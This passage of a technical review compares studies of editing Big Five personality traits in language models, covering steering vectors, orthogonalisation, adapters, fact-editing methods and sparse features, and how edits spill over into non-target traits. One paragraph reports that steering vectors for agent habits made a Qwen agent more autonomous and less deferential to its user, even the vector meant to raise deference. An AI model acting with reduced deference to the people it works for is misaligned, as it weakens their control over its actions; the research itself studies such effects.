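| C0 | unaltered | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| C1 | 0.000 | close to C5 | close to C5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| C2 | 0.000 | 3.0 (two reversed) | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| C3 | 0.466 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| C4 | 0.527 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| C5 | 0.000 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

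Using C5 to remove all the overlap between the trait vectors reduced the largest spillover by only 0.2 points in Llama and about 0.4 in Ministral. This is the paper's central result, and it is strong evidence that making the vectors orthogonal is not enough to separate the traits. The reduction still changes which trait moves most. With the original vectors, some non-target trait moved at least as far as the target in eight of the ten edits. With C5, this happened in only two, openness in Llama and neuroticism in Ministral.

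On average, C5 did not reduce steering strength, although the abstract says it can. The target effect stayed at 3.1 in Llama and rose from 2.8 to 2.9 in Ministral, so the substantial loss of strength in the earlier paper did not recur.

Although C1 is called soft, it must have been nearly the same as C5. Some overlap would remain if γ were at all large, and Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim report none, so γ must have been close to zero. Comparing the two versions therefore gives a rough check on noise. When the researchers steered extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism in Llama, the two versions gave scores within 0.25 points of each other. In Ministral the largest difference was 0.33. Single-cell differences of about a third of a point between the other versions may therefore be noise.

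In Llama, C2 reversed two traits. The vector meant to raise conscientiousness lowered it by 3.00 points, and the extraversion vector lowered extraversion by 3.13. Both vectors still moved their own traits by about three points, so they kept the trait and lost only the sign. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim conclude instead that the order-dependent subtraction destroys the meaning of the vectors. They also report the share of the original signal that each vector retained, which for C2 falls as low as −1.00, the value for an exactly reversed vector. Standard software for the subtraction can flip a vector's sign, which may be all that happened.

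If so, multiplying the conscientiousness vector by −1 corrects it. The edit then changes conscientiousness by +3.00, openness by −0.11, agreeableness by −0.22, neuroticism by +0.11 and extraversion by −2.33. Three of the four side effects are now close to zero, which makes this the cleanest edit in the paper apart from its large effect on extraversion. Across all five edits in Llama, average spillover was 1.6 points with C2 and 2.2 with C5. So the geometry of the vectors affects spillover, even though a zero cosine doesn't eliminate it.

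A single case supports the same conclusion. Steering extraversion in Llama changed neuroticism by only 0.13 points with C3, compared with −2.50 with C5, although C3 left more overlap between the vectors. But C3 had a larger effect on conscientiousness, −1.75 compared with −0.38.

The researchers also report that fluency, which they measured in Llama on a scale from 1 to 5, fell with C3, C4 and C5. When openness was raised, fluency dropped from 5.0 in the earlier paper to about 4.4, and when openness was lowered, it dropped from 3.8 to about 2.8. For extraversion, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 when the trait was raised and from 4.3 to 3.6 when it was lowered. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim think the correction removes shared components that the model needs for fluent, expressive text.

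The openness comparison is weak evidence for this because the openness contrast was only 1.2 points in the earlier run. The new runs moved openness by about 3 points, and stronger steering alone could have made the text less fluent. Fluency also fell as much with C4, which left much of the overlap in place, as with C5, which removed all of it. The extraversion figures are more convincing because the extraversion contrast was about 3.0 in both papers.

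### Why perpendicular vectors can still move several traits

The simplest explanation is that a perpendicular vector can still contain a mixture of traits. For example, high-openness texts and high-agreeableness texts might both be warmer than their opposites. Each vector would then have components for openness itself, agreeableness itself and warmth.

| | Openness proper | Agreeableness proper | Warmth |
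|---|---|---|---|
| Openness vector, original | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Agreeableness vector, original | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Openness vector, after C5 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness vector, after C5 | −0.21 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The cosine between the two original vectors is 0.5. Formula C5 reduces it to exactly zero, but each vector keeps more than four fifths of its warmth. C5 makes the vectors orthogonal mainly by adding to each a small component opposite to the other trait, which offsets the warmth in the dot product. Both edits would still make the model warmer, and a judge might well score that warmth as extraversion or agreeableness.

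C2 would instead leave the openness vector unchanged, including its warmth. It would turn the agreeableness vector into (−0.41, 0.82, 0.41), which removes much more of that vector's warmth. This unequal treatment may be why C2 gave much less spillover for some traits than for others. A stricter test would make every vector perpendicular to the original vectors of all four other traits, but none of the six versions does this.

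Similar mixing occurs in real training texts. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that making vectors perpendicular did not eliminate interference when several traits were steered at once. For warmth and sycophancy, the high and low examples did not separate cleanly along the two vectors. The suggested cause is that some texts showed both traits, although each was meant to show only one.

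There may also be too few dimensions to keep the traits separate. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a small counterexample in which three independent concepts share a two-dimensional space. They can't all be perpendicular, so changing one affects the others. A language model has thousands of dimensions, but the steering method of Bhandari, Fay and colleagues projects the five trait vectors onto a smaller shared subspace that keeps over 95% of their variation. If that subspace has fewer than five dimensions, and the vectors are made perpendicular before the projection, the projection brings back some of the overlap.

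The later layers of the model are a further source of spillover. Let sⱼ(**h**) be the score for trait j that eventually results from the activation **h**. Adding α**v**ᵢ changes this score by approximately

α(∇sⱼ·**v**ᵢ) + ½α²(**v**ᵢᵀ**H**ⱼ**v**ᵢ).

The gradient ∇sⱼ is the direction in activation space that raises the score fastest, and **H**ⱼ describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The formula doesn't contain **v**ⱼ·**v**ᵢ, the product that becomes zero when the vectors are made perpendicular. The first term vanishes only if **v**ᵢ is perpendicular to the gradient, which can point in a quite different direction from **v**ⱼ. Even then, the second term can remain, and it matters more under strong steering because it grows with the square of α.

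Traits outside the Big Five can also be coupled, even when their steering vectors are nearly orthogonal. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for five working habits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference to the user. The largest cosine between any two vectors was 0.086. Yap ran the agent, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 50 tasks with each vector and measured all five habits from its tool calls. Every vector made the model more autonomous and less deferential, including the one meant to increase deference. The persistence vector raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and lowered persistence by 0.52.

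Some of this follows from the scoring, because Yap counted a run as deferential if the model asked the user a question and as autonomous if it did not. Most of the vectors also act at different layers, so the angles between them mean little. The tool-use and risk-calibration vectors do share a layer, where their cosine is −0.065. In at least this one model, these nearly perpendicular vectors had similar effects on behaviour, increasing autonomy by 0.68 and 1.29 standard deviations.

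*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many geometrically distinct vectors produced the same outputs in tests on two models and five traits. The angle between two steering vectors is therefore poor evidence that traits are either coupled or independent. The large cosines in the earlier personality paper don't prove that the traits must move together, and only the measured scores can settle that question.

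### A "broader social axis"

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim interpret the matrices as movement along a "broader social axis". On this account, raising openness moves the model towards a generally open, conscientious, outgoing, agreeable and calm character, because those qualities occur together in its training text. The five vectors would then all push the model in roughly the same direction.

On this account, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness should rise and fall together, and neuroticism should move the opposite way. For the perpendicular vectors, 18 of the 20 shifts in non-target traits have the predicted sign in Llama, and all 20 do in Ministral.

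This view also predicts that all rows of the matrix have the same proportions between traits. If there were only one axis, each row would be a multiple of a single profile, and edits would differ only in strength. The best-fitting profile for each model accounts for 88% of the sum of squared entries in Llama's matrix and 94% in Ministral's. Five equally strong edits with no spillover would give 20%. One dominant axis is therefore a good first description of both models.

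The two exceptions in Llama involve conscientiousness and extraversion. Extraversion was 1.11 points lower when conscientiousness was raised than when it was lowered, whereas the single profile predicts that it would be about 1.3 points higher. This difference is larger than the noise, and C3 and C4 gave −1.22 for the same effect. Steering extraversion changed conscientiousness by −0.38, which is close to the noise. Llama seems to have at least one further dimension, along which higher conscientiousness goes with lower extraversion.

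Psychologists have proposed a Big Two model of human personality, which groups conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism as stability, and extraversion and openness as plasticity. Conscientiousness and extraversion belong to different groups, so they need not rise together. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) tested this structure by steering the Big Five in 13 models from the Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families. Steering one trait also moved others, although the target trait generally moved most.

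The Big Two pattern held in only 46% of the cases they checked. They looked at four pairs of traits in each model, and a pair passed only if its correlations had the predicted sign no matter which trait they steered or in which direction. This test is strict, since one weak correlation could make a pair fail. But a single social axis predicts the same signs for those four pairs, so the result counts equally against the single-axis view. The axis fits Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B much better than it fits this larger group of models.

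The failed neuroticism edit in Ministral is also hard to explain on this account. It lowered the other four traits by 0.5 to 1.1 points, as the axis predicts, but left neuroticism unchanged, when a move along the axis should have raised it.

The word "social" is also an interpretation. People tend to admire the four traits that rise together and dislike the fifth, so a general scale from pleasant to unpleasant answers would produce shifts with the same signs.

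### How strong the coupling is

*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* concludes in its abstract that the traits occupy a "slightly coupled subspace", though it also calls the dependence between the vectors "substantial". "Substantial" is the better word, because "slightly" is hard to reconcile with the results. Non-target traits moved 69% as far as the target on average even after the researchers removed all the overlap, and steering agreeableness in Llama moved every other trait by at least 2.4 points on a five-point scale.

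Despite this much spillover, eight of the ten edits with C5 changed their target trait more than any other trait. All ten of Baines and colleagues' adapters did the same in Llama.

Llama's matrix is invertible, so an operator could still, in principle, cancel the side effects by combining edits. If effects add up and grow in proportion to steering strength, raising the openness contrast by 2.9 points without changing the other four traits would require adding the openness vector at the strength used in the experiment, conscientiousness at 1.2 times that strength, extraversion at 0.5, agreeableness at 0.1 and neuroticism at 2.1. The total strength is almost five times that of a single edit, and most of the extra steering goes into making the model more neurotic, because the other vectors make it calmer. Lowering openness with one vector at the original strength had already reduced fluency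 to about 2.8 out of 5.

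## Whether models and editing methods agree

The studies that found nearly separate traits and the study that found coupled ones used different models and different editing methods. Baines and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, while Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. Spillover should keep roughly the same pattern across models and editing methods if it comes from the way language models represent personality, but it should vary if it comes from a particular editing method or set of training texts.

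### The ten adapters on a second model

In September 2026 a research project trained Baines and colleagues' ten adapters for Qwen3.5-4B. It published the results on an unsigned, unreviewed website, mainly on two pages, *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* and *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*. The pages document the procedure in detail, but the results deserve more caution than those in a signed paper.

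Claude Sonnet 4.6 condensed the original descriptions of the ten characters to about 200 words each, and the project added an instruction to hold everything else at its normal baseline. GLM-4.5-Air, the original teacher model, wrote the pairs of answers for 436 prompts. The project trained each adapter on its pairs by direct preference optimisation and skipped the later training on self-reflections. Each edited model then answered 24 open-ended prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the answers on all five traits from 1 to 7 without being told which adapter had produced them. It rated some of the answers twice, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.73 for extraversion to 0.90 for conscientiousness.

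The results are percentages of the room left on the scale. If a trait scores b before the edit and x after it, the shift is

- 100 × (x − b)/(7 − b) when the score rises, and
- 100 × (x − b)/(b − 1) when it falls.

A shift of +50 means the trait's score rose half the distance from its unedited value to 7. Unedited Qwen scored 5.57 on openness, 5.59 on conscientiousness, 4.12 on extraversion and 4.68 on agreeableness. It scored 4.59 on emotional stability, which the project measured in place of neuroticism, so the table reverses the sign of that shift to show neuroticism. Target traits are in bold.

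| Edit | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise openness | **+68** | −35 | −7 | −6 | +13 |
| Lower openness | **−23** | −13 | −4 | −16 | +5 |
| Raise conscientiousness | −8 | **+35** | −4 | −5 | −8 |
| Lower conscientiousness | −27 | **−48** | −20 | −7 | +33 |
| Raise extraversion | −28 | −35 | **+64** | +39 | +12 |
| Lower extraversion | −6 | −9 | **−21** | −4 | −27 |
| Raise agreeableness | −27 | −26 | +7 | **+60** | −19 |
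| Lower agreeableness | −10 | −10 | −11 | **−36** | −1 |
| Raise neuroticism | −16 | −22 | −12 | 0 | **+26** |
| Lower neuroticism | −15 | −6 | −7 | −8 | **−10** |

All ten adapters moved their target trait in the intended direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait. The adapter for lowering extraversion reduced neuroticism more than extraversion, perhaps because the judge scored quiet answers as calm. The adapter for lowering neuroticism reduced it only slightly and reduced openness more.

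The target trait moved most in eight of the ten edits when changes are measured in percent, but in only six when they are measured in points, with a near tie for lowering extraversion. For example, the edit meant to increase openness raised it by 68% and lowered conscientiousness by 35%. Openness started so low that its rise was only 0.97 points, while conscientiousness fell by 1.61 points.

The average high-minus-low contrast is 2.2 points for the target trait and 0.6 for a non-target trait. Spillover is therefore 28% of the target effect, compared with 69% in the steering experiments of Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim. The direction of the spillover also differs. In Llama and Ministral, the four traits other than neuroticism nearly always rose and fell together, while neuroticism moved the opposite way. In Qwen, only 11 of the 20 non-target contrasts have signs that fit this pattern, about as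 many as expected by chance.

Spillover in Qwen looks larger, at 49% of the target effect, when measured from the unedited model, because openness and conscientiousness fell under every edit aimed at another trait. These declines partly cancel in the contrasts, and some of them may be drift.

The raising and lowering adapters did not learn exactly opposite changes, although their character descriptions were opposites. Exactly opposite changes would lie along the same line in weight space, but these lie along lines 65 to 83 degrees apart, depending on the trait. The side effects are also uneven. Raising extraversion increased agreeableness by 39%, while lowering extraversion reduced agreeableness by only 4%.

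The Qwen and Llama experiments used different models, edits, training texts and judges, so comparing them can't show which difference changed the pattern. A comparison within Qwen comes closer to isolating the effect of the edit.

### Four ways to build an edit for one model

The project already had 100 adapters, each for a single adjective that marks the high or low end of a trait, such as "extraverted", "neat" or "fearful". It used them to build the ten edits in three more ways, and scored the new versions with the same judge, prompts and percentage scale.

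- For the merged edits, it averaged the adapters for a trait's high-end adjectives, subtracted the average for the low-end ones, and added the difference to the model's weights at a scale of 2 or −2. The website calls these steering axes, but they change the weights and not the activations. They resemble the weight arithmetic of Sun, Baek and Kim.
- For the adjective averages, it tested each adapter separately and averaged the scores.
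- For the third version, it repeated the adjective averages with adapters that also included some training on self-reflections.

| Construction | Target moved most | E when raising extraversion | A when raising extraversion | C when raising extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated adapters | 8 of 10 | +64 | +39 | −35 |
| Merged edits | 8 of 10 | +50 | −13 | −9 |
| Adjective averages | 7 of 10 | +24 | −12 | −19 |
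| Adjective averages with self-reflection | 8 of 10 | +30 | −18 | −19 |

The counts are nearly the same, but the spillover differs. The dedicated adapter that raised extraversion made Qwen much more agreeable, whereas the other three constructions made it slightly less so. Across all 40 non-target shifts, the dedicated adapters correlate at only about 0.3 with each of the other constructions. Noise lowers these correlations, since each dedicated-adapter shift is based on one adapter and 24 answers. The merged edits and the adjective averages correlate at 0.73, but they come from the same adapters, so some agreement is inevitable.

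Merging sometimes gave the cleanest edits. The merged edit for higher openness raised its target by 74% and moved no other trait by more than 9%. This may be because subtracting the low-end adapters removes changes common to both groups, such as a general loss of conscientiousness. But the merged edit that raised neuroticism also reduced agreeableness by 45%, while the dedicated adapter left agreeableness unchanged.

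In all four constructions, lowering neuroticism moved at least one other trait as much as neuroticism itself. Lowering extraversion moved extraversion the most in only one construction, where it changed by 33% and the next trait by 32%. Raising conscientiousness depended more on the construction. The adjective averages didn't raise it at all, and the project's first explanation was Qwen's high starting score. The dedicated adapter then raised it by 35% from the same starting score, so the high score can't be the full explanation.

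### Three models and four methods

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, varied the model and the method systematically. They studied 24 traits, including narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy and several ethical outlooks. Only agreeableness and neuroticism belong to the Big Five. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Hunter and colleagues tried to raise each trait in up to four ways:

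- a system prompt that asks for the trait;
- few-shot prompting, which places eight example answers before the question;
- fine-tuning an adapter on 50 example answers;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a judge rates high in the trait.

After each edit, a judge scored the model on all 24 traits from 0 to 100. The researchers converted each score s to log[q/(1 − q)], where q = (s + 0.5)/101. This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 95 to 99 counts for more than a rise from 50 to 54. They averaged the converted scores for each trait and divided by their standard deviation. Spillover is the difference between this standardised score and the unedited model's. They excluded 24 of the 240 attempts to raise a trait because the target trait moved by less than 0.2 units.

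They then tested how well different sources of information predicted the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the prediction puts all the shifts in the right order.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with fine-tuning spillover |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompts in the same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning in the same model | 0.42 |
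| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The edited model's own forecasts | 0.24 |

Agreement between pairs of the three models averaged 0.69. Spillover was therefore easier to predict from a different model edited in the same way than from the same model edited differently. This also held for reinforcement learning, where the other models predicted spillover at 0.63 and system prompts in the same model predicted it at 0.52. Few-shot prompting predicted fine-tuning spillover inconsistently, at 0.67 in the base version of Qwen but only 0.16 in the assistant version, where six of the 24 few-shot attempts had failed.

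These results suggest that the method matters more than the model, but the training text may explain part of the difference. All three models learned from the same 50 examples for each trait. Reinforcement learning used no example answers, and its spillover resembled fine-tuning's the least. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their examples never express a single trait cleanly, and that they can't separate the effects of the examples from those of the model or the training.

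An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows how much the source of the text can matter. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers that three other models had written without targeting any trait. Llama's scores shifted towards those of the model that wrote the answers when that model was Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.90) or GPT-4.1 mini (0.71). For Nemotron, the correlation was 0.38, which was no better than chance. Drift may also account for some of the agreement, since a model's average shift under its other edits predicted its fine-tuning spillover with a correlation of 0.58.

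The size of the spillover was more consistent than its pattern. Across 237 successful edits with all the methods, the average non-target trait moved 0.27 times as far as the target in the median case. This ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and type of model, and stronger edits generally produced more spillover. The ratio isn't directly comparable with the 69% for steering in Llama and Ministral, because Hunter and colleagues averaged over 23 non-target traits, many only remotely related to the target, used a different scale, and measured shifts from the unedited model.

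The fine-tuning results also contain almost no successful Big Five edits. Fine-tuning did not raise neuroticism in any of the three models, and it raised agreeableness only in the base version of Qwen. The correlation of about 0.7 is therefore good evidence that models agree on personality traits in a broad sense, but weak evidence about the Big Five.

The two traits change more often as side effects. Fine-tuning for certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2 units on average, and fine-tuning for cooperation lowered it by 0.52, although cooperative people tend to be agreeable.

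Methods also differed in how symmetric the spillover was. Under reinforcement learning, how raising trait A affected trait B moderately predicted how raising B affected A (correlation 0.56). Under fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.18, so if fine-tuning a model to be warmer makes it less careful, fine-tuning it to be more careful won't necessarily make it colder.

The broad groupings of traits were much more stable. Hunter and colleagues pooled the edits from all methods within each model and ran a factor analysis on 19 traits. Each model produced nearly the same three factors, with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreeableness, care for the user and low punitiveness formed one factor, and neuroticism had a weak negative link to it. Models and methods may therefore agree on which traits tend to go together but disagree on the effect of a particular edit.

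According to the persona selection model, one explanation of spillover, a language model learns many characters from its pre-training text, and later training makes some of them more likely. Raising agreeableness would then make agreeable characters more likely, along with their other typical qualities, whichever method researchers used. The shared factors fit this idea, and Hunter and colleagues consider it directionally correct. But it doesn't explain why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have such different side effects.

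### Prompting, adapters and steering on the Big Five

Handa and colleagues compared prompting, adapters and steering on the Big Five. They tested prompting and adapters on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but steering only on Gemma. Their prompts showed the model examples of all five traits before asking for one. A classifier measured how much more often the answers expressed the target trait, on a scale from 0 to 1.

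They didn't measure the other four traits after each edit, so we can't tell from their scores whether the methods cause the same spillover within the Big Five. They did measure side effects on other tests. The table shows the gain in the target trait on Gemma and then the change in accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A change of −0.45 is a loss of 45 percentage points.

| Edited trait | Prompting | Adapter | Steering |
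|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.24 / −0.07 | +0.21 / −0.09 | +0.10 / −0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.81 / −0.07 | +0.78 / +0.01 | +0.29 / −0.43 |
| Extraversion | +0.91 / −0.06 | +0.78 / 0.00 | +0.64 / −0.14 |
| Agreeableness | +0.50 / −0.07 | +0.97 / −0.13 | +0.44 / −0.45 |
| Neuroticism | +0.97 / −0.08 | +0.95 / −0.15 | +0.50 / −0.25 |

Editing the same trait had very different side effects depending on the method. Steering for conscientiousness had about a third of the effect of prompting but reduced accuracy six times as much. Side effects could also go in opposite directions. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, steering for conscientiousness raised the bias score by 22.1 points, while the conscientiousness adapter lowered it by 12.4. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but accuracy losses of more than 40 points are too large to dismiss as noise.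 Steering that strong damages the model's answers in general, and a judge may score some of that damage as a change in personality.

Openness had the smallest gain with every method on Gemma, and also with prompting and adapters on Llama. Handa and colleagues think language models are already open by default, which leaves little room for improvement. They also found that conscientiousness contaminated their openness vectors, and tried to remove it in three steps:

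1. They kept only the openness examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence.
2. They subtracted the average activation for conscientiousness texts from the average for openness texts, which gave a direction from conscientiousness towards openness.
3. They combined this direction with the original openness vector and rescaled the result.

This process, called purification, left steering with a gain of only 0.10 on openness, still less than prompting or the adapter achieved. It is unclear whether purification removed the contamination, because there are no conscientiousness scores. The second step could also overcorrect, because a vector that points away from conscientiousness may make the model careless.

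The contamination fits the steering results for Llama and Ministral, where openness and conscientiousness rose together. In the Qwen adapters, conscientiousness fell when openness rose. The relationship between the traits therefore seems to depend on how researchers build the edit.

### Edits borrowed from factual knowledge

Researchers have also adapted methods for correcting facts in a model, such as the location of a landmark, to edit personality. *Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt. It limited each edit to the model's opinion on one topic, such as the band Coldplay, and covered neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness. It left out openness and conscientiousness because they are harder to recognise in a short opinion.

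Mao and colleagues didn't score the non-target traits separately. Their classifier assigned each answer to one of the three traits, so an answer that became both more extraverted and more neurotic still received one label. The study measured unwanted changes in answers on other topics, but not in other traits. With the most successful method, which put examples in the prompt, 72% of answers from Llama-2-7B received the intended label. Most of the rest were labelled extraversion or neuroticism, but those were also the most common labels before editing, so the edit may simply not have changed many of these answers.

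Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, used the same three traits but edited the activations. They trained a linear classifier at each layer to recognise which trait the prompt had requested. As the model generated each word, they checked whether its activation **h** was on the target trait's side of the boundary. If not, they added

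**Δ** = [log(p/(1 − p)) − b − **w**·**h**] **w** / ‖**w**‖²,

where **w** and b are the classifier's weights and bias for the target, and p is the probability they wanted it to assign. This is the smallest push that brings the classifier's output to p. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, its size changes from word to word.

Ju and colleagues made the task difficult by asking for one trait in the prompt and editing towards another. Editing from neuroticism to agreeableness succeeded in 2% to 3% of cases across three Llama models. The reverse edit succeeded in 45% of cases in Llama-2-7B and 49% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They describe both directions as hard and point out that the two traits are far apart in the middle layers, with extraversion between them. Distance alone can't explain the difference in success rates, because it is the same in both directions.

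Their two measures are the share of answers with the intended label and a rating of how well the answer fits the target trait. Neither measures how far the other traits moved. The share of intended labels can be high even when a method completely fails to control the trait. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, MEND, an older weight-editing method, succeeded in 94% to 97% of edits towards extraversion and in none towards the other two traits, most likely because the classifier labelled nearly every answer extraverted, whatever the target.

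A later method, presented in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), changes the weights with very little data. It treats a model's statements about itself as facts. Just as a factual edit replaces "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris", this method changes how the model completes "I usually feel more persuaded by". Each personality change takes twelve such edits.

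Each edit works on one weight matrix W. The vector **k** represents the word "I" in its context, and **v** represents the desired completion. The new matrix is

W′ = W + (**v** − W**k**)(**k**ᵀC⁻¹)/(**k**ᵀC⁻¹**k**),

where C describes how such vectors normally vary. Multiplying W′ by **k** gives exactly **v**, as intended. For any other vector **x**, the output changes by (**v** − W**k**) times (**k**ᵀC⁻¹**x**)/(**k**ᵀC⁻¹**k**). The change is zero only if **x** has no overlap with **k** in this sense.

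The formula gives a reason to expect that an edit to one kind of self-description will affect others. A model also uses "I" when it describes its worries, habits and friendships, and the vectors for "I" in these contexts may resemble **k**.

Hwang and colleagues didn't test whether models or editing methods agree on how editing one Big Five trait shifts the other four. They worked mainly with the Myers-Briggs types, and their Big Five results give each edited model's score only on the trait it was edited for. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, separate edits reduced the rate of agreeable answers from 0.83 to 0.65, raised the rate of neurotic answers from 0.23 to 0.39, and lowered conscientiousness only from 0.75 to 0.70. On Mistral-7B, conscientiousness fell by 0.15, three times as much as on Qwen, so even the effect on the target trait varied with the model.

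### Steering with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, so researchers can steer with only the features that express the target trait and leave out those that merely accompany it.

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, edited Big Five traits in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model using an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They searched for the number and strength of features that best expressed each trait without reducing MMLU accuracy too much. The best openness edit amplified 25 features, while the best extraversion edit amplified nine. They didn't measure the other four traits, but they expect some to move, since the autoencoder doesn't fully separate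 concepts and its features may not match the Big Five. One of their examples supports this. With extraversion lowered, the model wrote "I'm just so tired, I can't even think about talking to my family", which could also raise its neuroticism score.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, used the same DeepSeek model but steered each trait with a single feature. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of sentences, each pair using the same situation and grammar but opposite reactions. They looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other, then checked whether each feature changed the model's answers. The second check was necessary because one feature was active in 88% of the high-conscientiousness sentences and 10% of the low ones, yet steering with it barely changed the output. A direction that identifies a trait in text doesn't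 necessarily control it, which may be one reason steering methods disagree.

On the TRAIT questionnaire, the selected features mostly moved their target traits in both directions and left nearly all answers valid. Ordinary difference-of-means steering made about 20% of answers invalid for conscientiousness and extraversion, and almost all for neuroticism.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the steered models on social skills. Higher extraversion improved teamwork but worsened attention to detail. Higher openness improved creativity but made the models worse at managing responsibilities, and higher neuroticism weakened goal-setting and rule-following. They regard these changes as evidence that the features capture real personality traits, because people show similar trade-offs. Someone measuring spillover could count the same changes as lower conscientiousness.

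All three losses in conscientiousness also appear in the Qwen adapters, where raising extraversion, openness or neuroticism lowered it. Only the loss from raising neuroticism also appears with steering in both Llama and Ministral.

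## Which pairs of traits move together, and in which direction

The table below shows the effects in both directions for each of the ten pairs of traits, because editing openness may change extraversion by a different amount than editing extraversion changes openness. In each cell, the figure before the slash is the change in the second trait when the first is edited, and the figure after it is the change in the first when the second is edited. In the openness–extraversion row, for example, "3.0 / 1.9" means that steering openness in Llama changed extraversion by 3.0 points, while steering extraversion changed openness by 1.9.

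| Pair | Llama, steered (points, 1–5 scale) | Ministral, steered (points, 1–5 scale) | Qwen, adapters (points, 1–7 scale) | Qwen, raising only (% of room left) | People (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness–conscientiousness | 1.9 / 1.4 | 2.3 / 1.1 | −1.0 / 0.9 | −35 / −8 | 0.20 |
| Openness–extraversion | 3.0 / 1.9 | 2.7 / 2.4 | −0.1 / −1.0 | −7 / −28 | 0.43 |
| Openness–agreeableness | 2.7 / 2.9 | 2.8 / 2.0 | 0.4 / −0.8 | −6 / −27 | 0.21 |
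| Openness–neuroticism | −3.0 / −1.4 | −2.5 / −0.5† | 0.3 / 0.0 | +13 / −16 | −0.17 |
| Conscientiousness–extraversion | −1.1 / −0.4 | 0.7 / 2.1 | 0.5 / −1.2 | −4 / −35 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness–agreeableness | 2.6 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 0.6 | 0.1 / −0.7 | −5 / −26 | 0.43 |
| Conscientiousness–neuroticism | −2.0 / −2.5 | −1.6 / −0.9† | −1.4 / −0.7 | −8 / −22 | −0.43 |
| Extraversion–agreeableness | 1.3 / 2.4 | 3.0 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 0.5 | +39 / +7 | 0.26 |
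| Extraversion–neuroticism | −2.5 / −1.6 | −1.6 / −1.1† | 1.1 / −0.2 | +12 / −12 | −0.36 |
| Agreeableness–neuroticism | −3.1 / −3.1 | −2.3 / −0.5† | −0.4 / 0.3 | −19 / 0 | −0.36 |

The steering figures are high-minus-low contrasts for the perpendicular vectors that Bhandari and colleagues used. The Qwen figures are for the ten dedicated adapters in *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)*, where neuroticism is emotional stability with its sign reversed. The first Qwen column shows the published percentages converted to contrasts in points. A dagger marks results from Ministral's failed neuroticism edit, which are poor evidence about any pair.

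A contrast can reach 4 points in the steering columns but 6 in the first Qwen column, so the Qwen contrasts need to be reduced by a third before their sizes can be compared with the others. The "raising only" column compares the raised model with the unedited one. This comparison is impossible for Llama and Ministral because Bhandari and colleagues published only contrasts. The human figures are correlations, so they show which traits go together across a population, not what happens to a person's other traits when one changes.

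### Two pairs that agree in all three models

When researchers edit either conscientiousness or neuroticism, the other moves in the opposite direction in all three models. The definitions of the traits partly explain this. The questionnaire that Blas and colleagues used to steer 13 models divides each trait into six facets. Conscientiousness includes self-discipline, cautiousness and self-efficacy, while neuroticism includes immoderation and vulnerability, which are close to their opposites. A model that writes like someone who gives in to temptation and can't cope with pressure is likely to score low on conscientiousness and high on neuroticism.

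The link between low conscientiousness and high neuroticism is also stable in Qwen, where the same project built each edit in four ways. Lowering conscientiousness raised neuroticism by 25% to 35% of the room left on the scale in all four versions, and raising neuroticism lowered conscientiousness by 18% to 35%. Feng and colleagues' nervousness vector similarly made Qwen2.5-7B more careless.

Making Qwen less conscientious tends to make it more neurotic, but the link is much weaker in the desirable direction. Raising conscientiousness lowered Qwen's neuroticism by 17% at most, and in two versions neuroticism rose slightly. Lowering neuroticism never made Qwen more conscientious.

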